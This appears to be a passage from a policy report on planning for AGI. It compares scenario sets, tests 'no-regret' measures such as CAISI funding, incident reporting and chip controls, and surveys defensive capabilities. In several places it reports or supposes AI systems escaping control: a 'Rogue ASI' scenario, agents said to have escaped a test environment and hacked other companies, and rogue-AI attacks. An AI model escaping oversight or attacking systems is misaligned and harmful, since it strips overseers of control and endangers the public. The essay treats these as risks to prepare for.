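This is safer than planning only for the most likely future, because officials can still change the plan to account for the dangerous worlds. But it requires them to name a most likely world. If they cannot agree on one, they can use the last step of robust decision making and ask how probable World One would have to be before they preferred a different policy.

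### When export controls work too well

In another set of eight futures, a major danger comes from the success of American policy. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at RAND chose futures with large effects over likely ones. They reviewed existing research, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The eight futures combine two ways AGI could be developed, with one actor leading or several racing closely, and four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, AGI strengthens its adversaries, AGI weakens both, or AGI development halts.

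The researchers think centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor and that export controls are one way to influence it. In "The New '90s", American companies and the government develop AGI together while everyone else falls more than a year behind, possibly because the controls have kept China short of computing power. In "The Wild Frontier", the controls fail, and companies, criminals and small states all get AGI.

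"Mushroom Cloud Computing" is a future in which the controls help cause a conflict. China lacks advanced chips, sees the American lead growing and fears permanent decline, so it takes radical action, perhaps threatening to seize Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 under pressure from American sanctions. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated into the world economy, which might restrain it. Sullivan and Feldman warn of unintended escalation in World One but still recommend the tightest controls there. A planner who used only Sullivan and Feldman's worlds could easily overlook the risk that the controls might provoke an attack.

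The RAND futures are less suitable for scoring a policy, because half of the framework consists of outcomes. It makes little sense to test a strategy in a future that the scenario writer has already defined as an American success. The futures are more useful for finding assumptions. Two of them turn out well for the United States. In one, AGI favours neither attackers nor defenders, and America and its allies deploy it widely. In the other, "The New '90s", AGI favours attackers, and Washington takes direct control. An official who wants to share AGI widely with allies can see from these that the policy may depend on the balance between attack and defence.

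### Who controls the winner's AI

In World Two, the United States has superintelligence and no close rival. Sullivan and Feldman ask how Washington should use its lead and how it could win other countries' trust. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota worry more about which Americans would be in charge.

Their report follows a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and company representatives. The authors made 30 combinations from five rates of AI progress, high or low controllability, and one, two or many leading developers. They reduced these to five scenarios, choosing mostly extreme ones because they thought governments were neglecting them.

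In "AI Stall", progress almost stops but people keep finding new uses for existing systems. "Precarious Precipice" has very capable AI that could be one breakthrough away from AGI. "Hypercompetition" has several superintelligent systems under human control, and "Hyperpower" has just one. In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control the superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think people are highly unlikely to be able to control superintelligence if it arrives soon. They included the two scenarios with human control because some companies and policymakers hope for them.

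In "Hyperpower", a chief executive, a president or a small group around either could use the system to disable rivals and stay in power permanently. The authors doubt that even a well-established democracy's checks and balances would prevent this. They suggest putting such a system under an international body whose members, including rival military powers, could threaten to retaliate against any member that tried to seize it. Few governments would agree to that while they thought they were winning. But a planner who rejects this remedy can still test whether a strategy makes the danger worse. Export controls and a single national AI programme might both increase it, since they could help to produce a lone leader.

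In "Rogue ASI," export controls may slow foreign developers but do nothing about an American system that escapes. Heavy frontier spending could bring the danger closer unless it also paid for better means of control. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control, especially in World One, but it is not one of their three questions. Once superintelligence is clearly within reach, they suggest adding a question about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous, but by then there might be little time to prepare.

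### Turning AGI into power

Both sets leave out a future in which human-level AI lasts for years. Sullivan and Feldman allow for bounded AI or superintelligence, with nothing in between. Cass-Beggs and da Mota considered AGI but left it out of their selected scenarios because they expect it to be short-lived. They argue that once one system reaches human level, its owners can run many copies at high speed and could soon reach superintelligence. That is plausible, but a plan should not depend on AGI being short-lived.

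CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and identifies five ways it could change the balance between the United States and China. AGI could speed up economic growth, give a country more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, go out of control on a large scale, or have political effects at home and abroad.

A country gains from AGI only if it finds valuable tasks for it and performs them more cheaply than it could by other means. If an AGI system cost more to run than the engineers it replaced, for instance, owning it first would do little for economic growth. The case for heavy frontier spending is therefore weaker in any future where the country that develops AGI second is better at using it.

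CNAS also divides the competition into phases: both countries pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it, and eventually both do. Although the phases may blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives, they are useful to planners because a strategy may work in one phase and fail in the next. Controls that help the United States stay ahead might become more provocative when it is on the verge of AGI, and would be of little immediate help if China got there first. CNAS recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology in that case.

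### Problems with yes-or-no questions

The answers to the three questions affect one another, though a grid of eight worlds can make the questions look unrelated and the worlds equally plausible. For example, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so World Two could quickly turn into World One.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 70% chance that China races. If the two are independent, the chance of superintelligence without a Chinese race is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Now suppose China has a 90% chance of racing if superintelligence is coming and a 50% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a race is still 70%, but the chance of superintelligence without a race falls to 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A planner who ignored this connection would put too much effort into Worlds Two and Four.

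Government policy can also change the answers, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. Export controls are meant to make catching up harder, so scoring them separately in "hard" and "easy" worlds can miss their main benefit. Suppose the United States scores 80 if catching up is hard and 40 if it is easy, and export controls lower its score by 5 points either way. The controls then look worse than no controls in both worlds (75 versus 80, and 35 versus 40). But if they raise the chance that catching up is hard from 40% to 60%, they raise the expected score from 56 to 59.

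Planners can avoid this by asking about conditions that their policy does not determine. For testing export controls, "Could China catch up without American chips?" is a better question than "Is catching up easy?" The controls have little effect if China could catch up without the chips, but they may be very valuable if it could not, in which case planners should also consider how China would react.

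The question about China leaves out important middle cases. American Affairs describes Chinese advocates of "embodied AI", who think robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world are a better route to AGI than ever-larger language models. If they are right, China could be racing towards AGI while appearing to concentrate on applications. According to the journal, another view, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, is perhaps the most influential in practice. CNAS finds a messy mix of approaches in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's.

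### A minimum set

A future is worth including in the test if a plan that looks sensible would fail in it but pass in the others. By that standard, the test probably needs at least six futures.

| Future | Plan most likely to fail |
|---|---|
| The race is close and superintelligence is hard to copy (one version with America first, one with China first) | Waiting for clearer evidence, or assuming an American lead |
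| Powerful AI spreads quickly to rivals and criminals | Relying on secrecy or on being first |
| AI levels off near human ability and spreads gradually through the economy | Spending nearly everything on the frontier |
| Developers lose control of an advanced system, possibly an American one | Assuming that winning the race brings safety |
| A company or political faction uses AI to take power at home | Counting any American lead as a success |
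| A rival that fears permanent decline uses force | Tightening controls without planning for the response |

The list is a matter of judgement, and a smaller country would need a different list. Canada, for example, might replace the domestic power grab with a future in which an ally cuts off its access to advanced AI. Planners should also test plans against some combinations of futures, since a rival might use force just as an AI system was slipping out of control.

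Planners should keep the future in which AI levels off, the mildest of the six, because if every future tested is a disaster, almost any precaution looks justified. They should also test the plan against the extreme futures, even if these are improbable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would want a plan for AGI or superintelligence even if the chance of either within five years were only 5%.

Planners also have to keep their set of scenarios up to date. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. In the slowest, "The Plateau", CFG imagined that the models of 2026 would still fumble basic reasoning tasks, but by the end of that year AI was doing research-level mathematics. Progress could still level off, but governments, companies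 and criminals would already have far more capable systems than the scenario assumed.

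## Which actions pay off whichever future arrives?

Officials who disagree about which of the six futures is coming may still agree on actions that make sense in all of them. American think tanks have published lists of such actions, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to passing some of them. The think tanks call these actions "no-regret" or "low-regret", but few measures can meet the stricter "no-regret" standard.

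### The no-regret test

A no-regret move must at least cover its costs in every future that planners consider, and those costs include the opportunities it displaces. An action a passes if

B(a, f) − C(a, f) − O(a, f) ≥ 0 for every future f

where B is the action's benefit in future f, C is its cost, and O is the net benefit that the same money and attention would have brought elsewhere. Planners easily forget O. A $10 million programme that returns $12 million seems to gain $2 million. But if the officials running it would otherwise have run another $10 million programme that returned $15 million, the government is $3 million worse off.

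O should reflect what the government would actually have done with the money. Savage's formula for regret instead compares each action with the best choice in hindsight. By that standard, an action would pass only if it were the best one available in every future, and almost no action would pass.

A low-regret move may lose something in some futures, but never more than a small, known amount. The table gives invented net benefits for three projects, in millions of dollars.

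| Project | AI levels off | Serious AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Replace government software that already fails often | +10 | +400 |
| Keep a small emergency team on call | −5 | +300 |
| Build a second control system for the power grid | −2,000 | +30,000 |

The software project is a no-regret move, and the emergency team is a low-regret one. The second control system could save far more than either, but it could also lose $2 billion. Anyone who proposes it has to argue that the chance of an attack is at least 1 in 16.

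The team and the control system are both hedges, because they are meant to limit the damage if things go badly. A measure can be popular without being useful in every future. Both parties may support it because they expect the same future, or because somebody else will pay for it.

### What climate planners learned

The term "no-regrets" comes from climate policy, where it described steps governments could take while they still disagreed about how much damage warming would cause. Vanuatu's climate advisory board, NAB, defines no-regrets options as those whose ordinary benefits, such as cheaper energy and less local pollution, at least equal their cost to society. The definition leaves out any benefit from slowing climate change, which is why people also call these options "measures worth doing anyway". The equivalent rule for AGI leaves out the benefit of preventing an AGI crisis, so a measure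 must be worth its cost even if no crisis happens.

If such measures save money, why has nobody taken them already? According to the IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of a 2001 review by the UN's climate science panel, no-regrets options exist only where markets or institutions work badly and a government can correct the fault for less than the correction is worth. The review describes a long dispute over whether emissions cuts can save money. Studies that looked at technologies one sector at a time assumed that the economy was inefficient, so they sometimes found cuts that did, while models of the whole economy assumed that it was already efficient, so every cut had to cost something.

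AI planners can ask the same question. Companies probably report too few accidents, because a company that reports one is embarrassed while its competitors learn from it. This is a reason to expect that requiring reports would help.

The IPCC also noted that most studies had left out some of the cost of carrying out a policy, or some of the harm it did to other people. The IPCC (2007) found that side benefits could sometimes be about as large as the cost of cutting emissions, but that estimates varied widely. An analyst can therefore make almost any policy look free by using high estimates of its side benefits and leaving out the cost of administration.

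The 2001 review mentions a stricter definition, under which a no-regrets policy must not prevent a better outcome later. Climate researchers did not adopt it, but it suits AI policy, where some steps are hard to undo.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

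The blogger thezvi reprints the open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

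More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies also endorsed it. By a rough early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed, so the letter is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of the workforce's.

Some critics thought the letter too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, objected that better security and oversight would do little against machines that could improve themselves. State legislators behind three AI safety laws wanted action sooner, and in their own September letter, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

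The employees were asking for the option to slow AI research down. Its value depends on whether anyone ever needs to use it, but building the tools costs money either way.

### Twenty-three low-regret recommendations

Nine days later the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a detailed response, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found most support for the claim that automation was close. The length of software task that AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. In a simple forecast by METR, which measures AI abilities, AI would be doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It was less clear that automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its newest models were on a faster trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August.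 Fist and colleagues thought the risks plausible but hard to measure.

They interpret "pacing" as an if-then rule. The government and companies would first decide which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and set thresholds. Examples might be an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or designing an effective biological weapon that somebody could make cheaply. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the dangerous research into safety work, protecting society, or putting existing AI to wider use. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

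In a newsletter version, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They therefore set five criteria for anything the government does now:

- It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
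- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It should not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

The "or" in the third criterion makes this a low-regret test, because a cheap measure can qualify even if it brings no benefit in a quiet future.

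| Area | Recommendations | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | More disclosure about automated research, risks and incidents |
| State capacity | 3 | A stronger CAISI, clearer roles for agencies, better intelligence |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a very rapid rise in AI capabilities |
| Verification | 6 | Ways to check how others use their AI chips |
| Resilience | 2 | Cyber and biological defence |
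| The American lead | 7 | Tighter chip controls, protection against copying and theft, more electricity and data centres |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Talks with China and work among national AI institutes |

The risk-management proposal comes closest to a plan for the pacing itself. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research needs, and how to move researchers and computing power without ruining the companies. The Institute for Progress sees most of the value in making government and industry think through what they would do right after a sudden jump in capabilities, and it does not ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines. This requires little beyond officials' and experts' time, although the government would often need the same people for everything else on the list.

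The diplomatic proposals are similarly modest. Washington would use its AI dialogue with China to work on shared guidelines and discuss how each side might check the other's compliance. The talks could produce nothing or reveal something about American capabilities, but they would give the two governments a starting point if they later wanted an agreement quickly.

### Steps that suit different goals

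An action can also make sense even when people disagree about what their country wants. The RAND paper *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies and ends with several no-regret steps that could form the foundation of a national strategy.

In *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, the newsletter writer Pascal published a ChatGPT summary that lists six aims the United States could pursue: leading in AI technology, spreading AI through its own economy, becoming the hub of the world's AI networks, making AI safe, sharing the benefits among Americans, and sharing them with the world. A step that helps with all six is useful to people with different aims, even if they agree about the future.

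The ChatGPT summary recommends a permanent national AI strategy centre, safety institutions that can respond to incidents, and heavy investment in retraining workers and spreading AI. These recommendations may not match the no-regret steps in the work it summarises. RAND's February 2026 email, *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, gives Mazarr's priorities, which include AI competence in government, AI skills across society and less bureaucracy.

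These lists agree most closely with the Institute for Progress on building government expertise. They all cover incident response too, although the institute puts more weight on reporting. Mazarr is much more concerned with how well society adapts, while the institute concentrates on the most advanced AI systems and competition with China.

Even when planners agree on a broad type of action, such as training, they still need to judge each programme separately. A modest course that teaches officials to use existing AI might be worth its cost in any future, but a huge retraining programme might not. If AI levels off, many workers may have spent a year preparing for job changes that never happened.

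### CAISI's $84 million

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI models. The Institute for Progress wants it to have at least $84 million a year, a figure based on an earlier proposal for 184 staff. The institute also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, and some of its staff to work inside AI companies.

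If CAISI achieves nothing useful in a year without an AI emergency, the government loses $84 million, so the budget fails the strict test. But the loss is small by federal standards and known in advance, which makes the budget a low-regret move.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI emergency would cost $100 billion. CAISI would break even in expectation on its $84 million budget if it had a 0.084% chance each year of averting that loss, or about once in 1,200 years. If the loss were $10 billion, CAISI would have to avert it about once in 120 years.

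That is harder than it sounds, because p is the probability that an emergency occurs, CAISI recognises it in time, and somebody acts effectively on the warning. If the chances of these are 2%, 20% and 30%, p is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.12%, and the budget is worthwhile. If the chance of an emergency is only 1%, p falls to 0.06% and the budget is not worthwhile.

Opportunity cost could also change the answer. If the same money would have brought a net gain of $40 million elsewhere, CAISI has to produce $124 million in expected benefits, and a p of 0.12% is just too low. But CAISI's evaluations might help agencies choose better software even in quiet years. If those benefits always covered the budget and the forgone gain, CAISI would be a no-regret move. The institute plausibly argues that a stronger CAISI would help with a range of AI risks even without fully automated research, but it does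 not put a value on this.

The calculation also assumes that CAISI's budget is the only possible loss. If bad advice from CAISI kept a useful model off the market for months, the loss could be much larger. CAISI's testing and advice are therefore easier to call low-regret than any power to block a release.

### Reporting accidents

Incident reporting comes closer to passing the strict test because AI accidents already happen. Hospitals, banks and software companies can learn from a report of a security failure even if AI never improves again. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' escape in July.

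The institute names three federal bills. The FRONTIER Act would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would also require reports on internal models, for instance when one shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn about AI security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public.

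In August the institute still listed all three as current bills. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors published a revised outline of the bill on November 19. The revised bill would set a minimum federal standard and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

A narrower measure has advanced further. The House version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), would set up a programme to track and fix AI failures within the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The department would collect reports about its own systems, so it would benefit directly from what it learned.

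Requiring a short report on each serious accident would probably pay off whichever future arrives, provided that somebody reads the reports and can warn others. Broader rules are harder to justify in a quiet future. If companies had to report every internal model that speeds up research, officials might get so many reports that they missed the important ones. The reports could also reveal weaknesses to attackers if the government failed to protect them.

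Whistleblower protection does little harm when nobody needs it. Its main drawbacks are investigations into mistaken complaints and possible leaks of trade secrets. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers more than AGI, so it could be valuable even if AI progress levels off. It is probably a no-regret move if it gives employees a secure channel to the government, and a low-regret one if it also makes careless disclosure much more likely.

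### Watching foreign AI

American intelligence agencies already watch China, so the question is whether they should move more people and money to tracking its AI programme. The Institute for Progress recommends a joint organisation to collect information on Chinese AI companies, regulators and chipmakers, and to warn leaders when a dangerous development is close or somebody is evading American export controls.

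Intelligence gathering would be useful in many futures, but it is worth its cost only if it changes what somebody does. In the earlier choice between "race", "adopt widely" and "hedge", knowing the future was worth nothing under rapid spread, because the government would have hedged anyway. Even perfect intelligence fails the strict test, because in that future the government would spend money on spying and gain nothing.

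Better intelligence can still be low-regret if the agencies limit the downsides. Analysts who move to Chinese AI leave other work undone, perhaps on Russian weapons or terrorism. The institute would also give analysts across several agencies access to all the raw intelligence on Chinese technology. This would make them more likely to notice connections, but a single leak could expose more sources.

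The case for spending more on intelligence about rivals' progress towards AGI is strong, as long as the agencies tell leaders how confident they are. False alarms could do harm that far outweighs the analysts' salaries. If an agency wrongly reported that China was months from AGI, Washington might start a crash programme and provoke a real race. But poor intelligence can also lead to that mistake, and good evidence that a rival is not close to AGI could prevent it.

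### Chip controls are a bet

Chip controls could bring large benefits. The Institute for Progress estimates that American AI companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones and are about eight months ahead in capabilities. It thinks tighter controls could increase the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the capabilities lead. Stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models might add about seven more months.

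The institute supports three bills that were close to becoming law by early December. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict exports of the most advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips to catch smuggling. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

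Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to put all three into the final defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had commented on the chip measures without endorsing them.

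A measure fails the strict test if it does net harm in even one of the futures considered. Chip controls could fail if they provoked a rival that feared permanent decline, or if China quickly built good substitutes and American and allied companies lost sales there for little benefit.

The companies' possible losses are large. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's chief financial officer argues the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument may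 still be correct.

The bill would give Washington 150 days to negotiate with its allies, extendable by up to 90 days. If the talks failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict foreign companies' equipment, including repairs and software updates for machines already in designated Chinese factories. The Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing in November that his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing. In some futures the United States may need Dutch cooperation on AI more than it needs these restrictions.

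Nobody can show that these losses would stay below a small, known limit, so the MATCH Act is not low-regret either. It would also fail the stricter climate definition if it spurred China to build an industry that outlasted the controls. The Chip Security Act is a stronger candidate. The institute argues that checking a chip's location would reduce smuggling and could make it easier to export more chips to allies.

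Congress could still have good reason to pass the MATCH Act, because allowing the sales could also turn out very badly if a close race depends on computing power. Supporters can reasonably argue that such a race is likely enough, and the controls effective enough, to justify the risk of imposing them. But they need to make that argument, because calling the controls "low-regret" leaves it out.

### How neutral is the label?

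Reasonable people can object to actions labelled "low-regret", because whoever draws up the list chooses the futures, estimates the costs and decides whose losses count. Each of these choices can favour policies they already wanted. The Institute for Progress had recommended the $84 million for CAISI before it wrote about the employees' letter. Seven of its 23 recommendations aim to extend the American lead, and a Dutch official or an American who worries about provoking China might object to several of them.

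A reader of Fist and Khan's newsletter essay noticed another tension. Fist and Khan want to be able to steer companies away from the riskiest frontier research, but extending the American lead seems to require more frontier research. The institute answers that a longer lead would let American companies move computing power into safety work and wider use of AI. That is possible, but OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and either might use the extra months to try to beat the other.

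The institute's earlier support for some of its recommendations is weak evidence of bias, because a measure worth doing whichever future arrives will also appeal to people for other reasons. A better test is whether people who expect different futures, or want different things, support the recommendations too.

CAISI does fairly well on this test. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* centres its argument on winning the AI race and speeding up federal use of AI, with no mention there of preparing to slow research down. Yet it also argues that CAISI lacks proper funding and a basis in law. The Institute for Progress says it has recommended a CAISI budget of $50 million to $100 million a year.

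Chip controls also have broad support. Kasanmascheff notes that a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. But Republicans and Democrats who both expect a close race with China share an assumption, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the controls would pay off in a future where China no longer needs American chips.

People who list measures as paying off in every future can make that claim more trustworthy by publishing the futures they considered, the costs they counted and who would bear those costs. They can then ask an opponent to find a future in which each measure does serious harm. Opponents of the MATCH Act can find one easily, but it would probably be much harder to find one for a measure such as a short report on an AI accident.

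## Which capabilities would be useful in many different crises?

Congress could need only months to require companies to report AI accidents, but a stockpile of medicines or a tamper-proof meter for data centres would take longer, however much the government paid, because someone must first build the factory or invent the meter. A government that wants capabilities like these in a crisis must start on them before it knows which crisis is coming, and it should probably begin with those that would be useful in many different crises.

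In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe the problem from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They say defence planning has relied on the country developing its defences as fast as science gives its adversaries new options. Defences are slow to develop. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Meanwhile, AI is speeding up parts of science. It has helped to find nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year.

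AI also makes it affordable to pursue ideas that will probably fail. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians who produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of perhaps $1 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300, each idea costs 30 cents, and the AI search is better value even if each of its ideas is a million times less likely to work. This holds only where checking an answer is cheap, and in late 2025 the three researchers knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority. Still, the possibility of such a breakthrough is a good reason not to rely entirely on defences that take ten years to change.

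A long lead time can also count against a project. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right and there is no slowdown, a three-year project has at most a two-in-three chance of finishing in time. Projects that deliver something useful in their first few months therefore deserve some priority.

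### Safer software and manual backups

Criminals, hostile states and escaped AI systems would all look for flaws in software. The Institute for Progress supports two large projects to remove them. "Operation Patchlight", a three-year project, would give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing power to find and fix flaws in widely shared code before attackers used them. "The Great Refactor" would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common errors in how programs handle memory. Its target date is 2030, and the institute expects it to save billions of dollars in cybersecurity costs.

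The institute estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate they would grow more than a hundredfold during Patchlight's three years, so defenders would have to keep searching for flaws that earlier AI had missed. Translating code has a more lasting effect because it removes whole classes of flaw, although the new code may contain other mistakes.

Attackers can use the same tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while using them for defence. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US navy secretary says that whoever gets such capabilities first has a "significant but perishable" advantage. They can repair their own systems or plant hidden weaknesses in an opponent's. A national search for software flaws would therefore produce a list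 that spies and military hackers would want. The search could help attackers unless the people running it must promptly report the flaws to the software's maintainers.

Manual backups don't have this drawback. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that infrastructure operators should keep alternative communications and the ability to run their systems without AI, though he accepts that this is less efficient and costs money. To use invented figures, suppose a power company spends $5 million a year keeping staff trained to run its network by hand. If its AI control system failed, the backup would cut the outage from ten days to two. At $50 million per day of outage, that would save $400 million, so the backup is worth having if such a failure is likely at least once in 80 years. A company that has already let its experienced operators go would need longer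 to restore its ability to run the network by hand.

Data centre operators need a way to shut down a single AI system. One data centre may run systems for many customers, and Jackson points out that operators can find it hard to tell which system is causing trouble. If they can't shut down that system alone, they may have to choose between letting it run and cutting off all the other customers, possibly including a hospital.

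### Catching an outbreak early

The Institute for Progress wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for disease. The system would use metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can detect a germ nobody was looking for. The agency already collects samples from travellers, wastewater and patients, so this should be one of the quicker capabilities to build.

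Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner is one-eighth the size. But the warning is of little use without protective equipment and medicines. The institute also recommends a larger national stockpile of respirators and medical supplies, factories ready to switch to making new treatments, and advance orders for drugs that work against many viruses.

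These cost more, and most take longer. The price of a stockpile depends mainly on how many people it has to protect. If a reusable respirator cost $40, buying one for each of 20 million essential workers would cost $800 million, or ten years of the sequencing budget. The government can buy respirators now, but it may have to wait years for a new drug.

Defences against biological attacks may fall behind even if they are well funded. The institute acknowledges that attacks are cheaper and quicker to prepare than defences, and that AI is likely to help attackers more. Attackers often lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment. Detection and stockpiles limit the damage but don't remove the attackers' advantage. The institute therefore also wants Congress to make companies that sell made-to-order DNA screen their customers and orders, and it wants tighter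 limits on access to the pathogen data most useful to an attacker.

It is unclear how much AI helps novices to make biological weapons. As of mid-2025, the measured effect was not significant, though AI models have since improved on every biology benchmark. Generous and colleagues suggest stocking countermeasures around the country if such weapons become widely accessible, but they warn that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that might never appear. Spending on biological defences is easier to justify than spending on most AI defences, since natural epidemics will happen with or without AI. For that reason, the sequencing budget might even pass the no-regret test.

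### Finding out what happened

When an AI system causes harm, officials need to know what it is, what it can do and who is behind it. A government team might test the model on an isolated computer while other specialists traced the attack through network records. CNAS (2025) names incident response as a key government capacity, along with awareness of what AI can do and the ability to change policy quickly. Players in one of the exercises Smith and colleagues describe also struggled with slow attribution.

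How responders should handle a crisis depends on how they diagnose it. Jackson compares a power cut caused by a storm with one caused by AI. After a storm, crews clear fallen trees and repair the lines, but after an AI failure, they may have to find the system overloading the grid, shut it down and then clean up the power company's corrupted data. Emergency managers may not know which system to shut down or whether the law allows them to do it.

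Attribution also matters for deterrence, because an attacker who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail, and add that it might be impossible to deter or threaten a rogue AI. A government that mistook a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese one could start a war, so an attribution team has to be able to tell the president that it doesn't know yet, even when the president wants an answer.

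CAISI could provide part of this capability. The Institute for Progress proposes a minimum of $84 million a year for it and thinks that managing a response to automated AI research would probably take substantially more. The same specialists could advise health officials on biological risks, security agencies on cyberattacks and the Treasury on threats to banks. To do this, they need agreements with AI companies and good records to examine. Those records will show which AI agent took each action only if companies log it at the time, as Jackson wants them to.

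Generous and colleagues want the national laboratories to go further and use AI on a large scale to look for new threats. They argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover, so the United States has to run the search to find out. The search would probably improve the country's warning of new threats, but the researchers would be inventing some of the weapons they were worried about. A leak could do serious harm, and a rival that heard of the project might reasonably take it for a weapons programme.

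### Checking how AI chips are used

If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI research, each would want to know that the other was complying. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, expects an AI disaster that kills many people to push the two presidents into such a deal. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he says the technology to confidently verify that China had halted does not exist today. According to the Institute for Progress, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even by some optimistic counts.

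The institute describes four methods for checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Meters in a data centre could record power use and other signals that suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. Secure parts inside the chips could confirm facts about how the chips are used without revealing private data. Inspectors could re-run a small sample of the computing jobs and compare the results with what the other side reported. An AI inspector could examine secret records, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

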